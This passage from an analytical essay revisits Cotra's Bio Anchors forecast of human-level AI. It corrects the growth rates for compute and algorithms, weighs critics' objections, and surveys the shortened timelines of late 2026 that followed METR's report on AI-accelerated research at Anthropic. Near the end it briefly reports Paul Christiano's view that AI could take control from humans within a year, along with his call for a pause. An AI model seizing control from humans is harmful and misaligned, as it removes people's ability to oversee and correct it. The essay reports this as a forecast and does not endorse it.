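Cotra wrote that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to about 1.3-fold, reasoning that researchers can work directly towards a benchmark but not towards a system nobody has built. Matching AlexNet was an old, easy target and a poor guide to progress at the frontier, and lowering the figure made her error larger.

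Together, these errors explain the gap between the forecast growth in effective compute, 3.6-fold a year, and the measured 10.7-fold. Confusingly, 3.6 is also the measured growth in raw computation, before counting better algorithms. The forecast for raw computation must have been about 2.8, since 2.8 times 1.3 is 3.6. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, so at a steady rate:

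years = 12 ÷ log10(annual growth in effective compute)

| Inputs | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| All as forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Raw computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the corrections move the date from 2042 to 2032. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for more than eight of those ten years. Using the AlexNet rate without adjusting it downward would have brought the date forward by nearly four years. With Gundlach and colleagues' lower estimate of algorithmic progress, 2.1-fold a year, the wait from 2020 is about 14 years.

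This calculation is simpler than either model. For the gap to take until 2053 to close, effective compute would have to grow only 2.3-fold a year on average, so Cotra's date must also reflect slower growth later on, a larger gap, or both. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's full model, it gave a date of 2030.

The rerun also produces a forecast. Nobody has yet built such a system, so Alexander judges Cotra's date about 20 years late by comparing it with what informed people now expect. Five years of data can test her assumptions about growth, but not the twelve orders of magnitude. The corrected calculation also assumes that recent growth will continue, which would require raw computation to increase about three-millionfold between 2020 and 2032. Strohmaier and colleagues' 2005 forecast of supercomputer speeds failed because they extended an unusually fast period of growth.

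Cotra gave wide ranges, but put less than a 10% chance on AI arriving as early as the date Alexander now sees as the median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified a likely reason about two years after her report. Her model used a single fixed number for the rate of algorithmic progress, so its results could not reflect the uncertainty in that rate.

### Did the forecast fail on growth or on the target?

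The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. With enough decades of growth, even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one was still useful for calculating when there would be enough computing power. But he concedes the broader point that the result depended on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned algorithmic progress, almost in passing.

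Yudkowsky objected to the estimate of required compute. He argued that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware they need given that knowledge, and that only hardware availability has a trend anyone can extrapolate. He also noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to expect brains and machines to need similar amounts of computation.

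Yudkowsky has an imaginary Open Philanthropy reply that its model already includes better algorithms, which halve the computation needed every two to three years. He responds by testing that rate against the past. If it were right, someone using only methods from before the Transformer should have been able to match the language model GPT-2 with about twice its computation, and Go programmers using the methods of 2006 should have needed only eight to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power.

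Later evidence supports him on language models. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that the older design would have needed dozens of times as much computation at that scale. The brute-force Go machine that Hsu planned in 2007 would have been about 130 times as powerful as AlphaGo, and nobody knows whether it would have worked. These examples show that Cotra's rate was too low, as Alexander also concluded, but they don't rule out that some other rate could have worked.

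Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents then ask whether their calculation at least gives an upper limit. He answers that it does only if the method works, which he doubted. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Hsu's estimate for Go is likewise an upper limit only if brute force works. In AI, more computation has kept producing better models, and Alexander counts this as a success for Cotra. Yudkowsky also thought that the 2050s were too late, because researchers would find something better if deep learning took that long. He was right that the forecast was too late, but the progress came from the method he had doubted.

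People disagree about whether a new method has appeared since 2020. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Alexander considers this a minor change on the scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Some of his critics call it the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted, because it let models improve with less growth in training than before. Others reply that it can't replace training for long, since running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

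Critics also replied to Alexander in 2026 that growth rates were the easy part of the forecast, and that Cotra had wrongly estimated the hard part, which was how much computation human-level AI requires. They argued that averaging several anchors helps only if each one measures the right thing. If a calculation multiplies five factors and each is off by about a factor of two in a random direction, the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one factor has nothing to do with the answer, the other four can't correct for it. The critics took the nematodes as a sign that the process for choosing anchors was no longer tied to the question.

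Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast date. He adds that the choice of horizon makes little difference across twelve orders of magnitude. That seems to understate the difference, because going from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude, or more than seven years even at the measured growth rate. At the rate Cotra assumed, it adds more than 13 years, which exceeds the ten-year error from misjudging growth.

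The critics are right that the compute requirement is the least certain input, but nobody can yet say that it was wrong, because nobody has reached the target. Faster growth has also made an error in the requirement matter less. If the true requirement is a thousand times lower, roughly the error in the lattice QCD forecasts, the date comes about five years earlier at 3.6-fold annual growth but only three years earlier at 10.7-fold. An error as large as Google's for Sycamore would remove most of the twelve orders of magnitude.

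### How far the comparison with simulation holds

AI developers don't need a faithful copy of a brain to get useful behaviour, so shortcuts are more likely in AI than in brain simulation, where a faster computer can't make up for missing measurements. Moravec's estimate assumed a large shortcut. He estimated 10^14 operations a second, which is about 1,000 per neuron, and he admitted that this was probably too few to simulate one. He was counting on efficient programs to imitate the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for branching neurons is 100 million times higher than Moravec's.

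Yudkowsky argues that a machine could manage with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person recognises at a glance must take fewer than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous amount in parallel. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by doing their steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, so some tasks should need fewer total operations on a chip. This is a good argument that methods needing less computation exist, but it doesn't establish when anyone will find them. The training methods of 2020 instead used far more computation to produce a system than to run it.

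Human-level AI is a much vaguer target than a chess title or a proton's mass. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape under a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Language models became good at conversation before robots could match people at handling objects, so his forecast came true early if judged by conversation but has not yet come true if judged by robots. In the 2026 interview, Moravec said he had not expected neural networks to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people it is human, so soon.

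Vague targets can also hide extra requirements. A system that does well on one-hour tasks may fail on a month-long project because it loses track of its goal, or for other reasons that no estimate of the brain's computing power includes. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that AI systems could handle tasks that take people hours and were close to handling tasks that take a full day. By his account, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project guessed that serious self-improvement would require systems that can handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. Suitable training data for such long tasks may also be scarce.

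The largest shortcuts in Go, protein structure and weather came when researchers trained a network instead of using hand-written rules or physical equations. Cotra's estimate for AI already assumed a trained network, so the same switch can't reduce it again. Smaller gains are still available within learned methods, and they can accumulate. Lattice physicists cut their computation about a thousandfold while keeping their equations. Forecasters who already count 200% a year for algorithmic progress risk counting the same gain twice if they also subtract a future shortcut, because it may be part of the same trend.

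AI also differs from every earlier case because progress can speed up the remaining work. A program that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor, while a better weather model doesn't make the next one much faster to design. Davidson's model included this effect, and by late 2026 there was evidence of it.

### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed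 about 80% of it to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other laboratories reduced it to 1.4-fold. Results on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

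Growth of 10.7-fold a year since mid-2020 would have covered about 6.7 of the twelve orders of magnitude by the end of 2026, leaving 5.3. The rest would take until early 2032 at that pace, or until mid-2029 if the whole industry gained orders of magnitude twice as fast from then on. A 1.1-fold speedup, the low end of METR's estimates, would give 2031, and a 2.9-fold speedup, the high end, would give 2028. This is only an illustration, because METR measured progress on tasks at one company, and nobody knows how that converts into effective compute.

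The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, roughly meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

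Their forecasts had already moved several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed him, so he now thought a system would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, instead of three. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

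Like Bio Anchors, these forecasts estimate how much computing power AI will need, but they don't base the estimate on biology. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe how their model sets the effective compute required for automated coding. The model originally did this by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. In August they added two alternatives, which extrapolate AI revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers. Their preferred method subtracts one from the speed-up, estimates how often the result doubles, and extends the trend to the level they think full automation would need.

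This improves on counting neurons because new measurements can correct the estimate every few months. Forecasters still have to define what level counts as success, though. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which task length corresponds to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite length does. All the inputs also come from recent AI systems, so one unusual year can move them together, as the jump after METR's report suggests.

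Other forecasters shortened their estimates too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take control from humans within six to 12 months, and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. Because these forecasters were responding largely to the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

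Yudkowsky cites Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always place human-level AI 30 years ahead. Cotra's 2020 median was exactly 30 years away, but Lifland and colleagues' forecast, made in November 2026, was for 2027. Their forecast also has a clearer target than most earlier ones, and its date is close enough to check soon. But it is conditional on developers not slowing down, so if they do, 2027 could pass without testing it.
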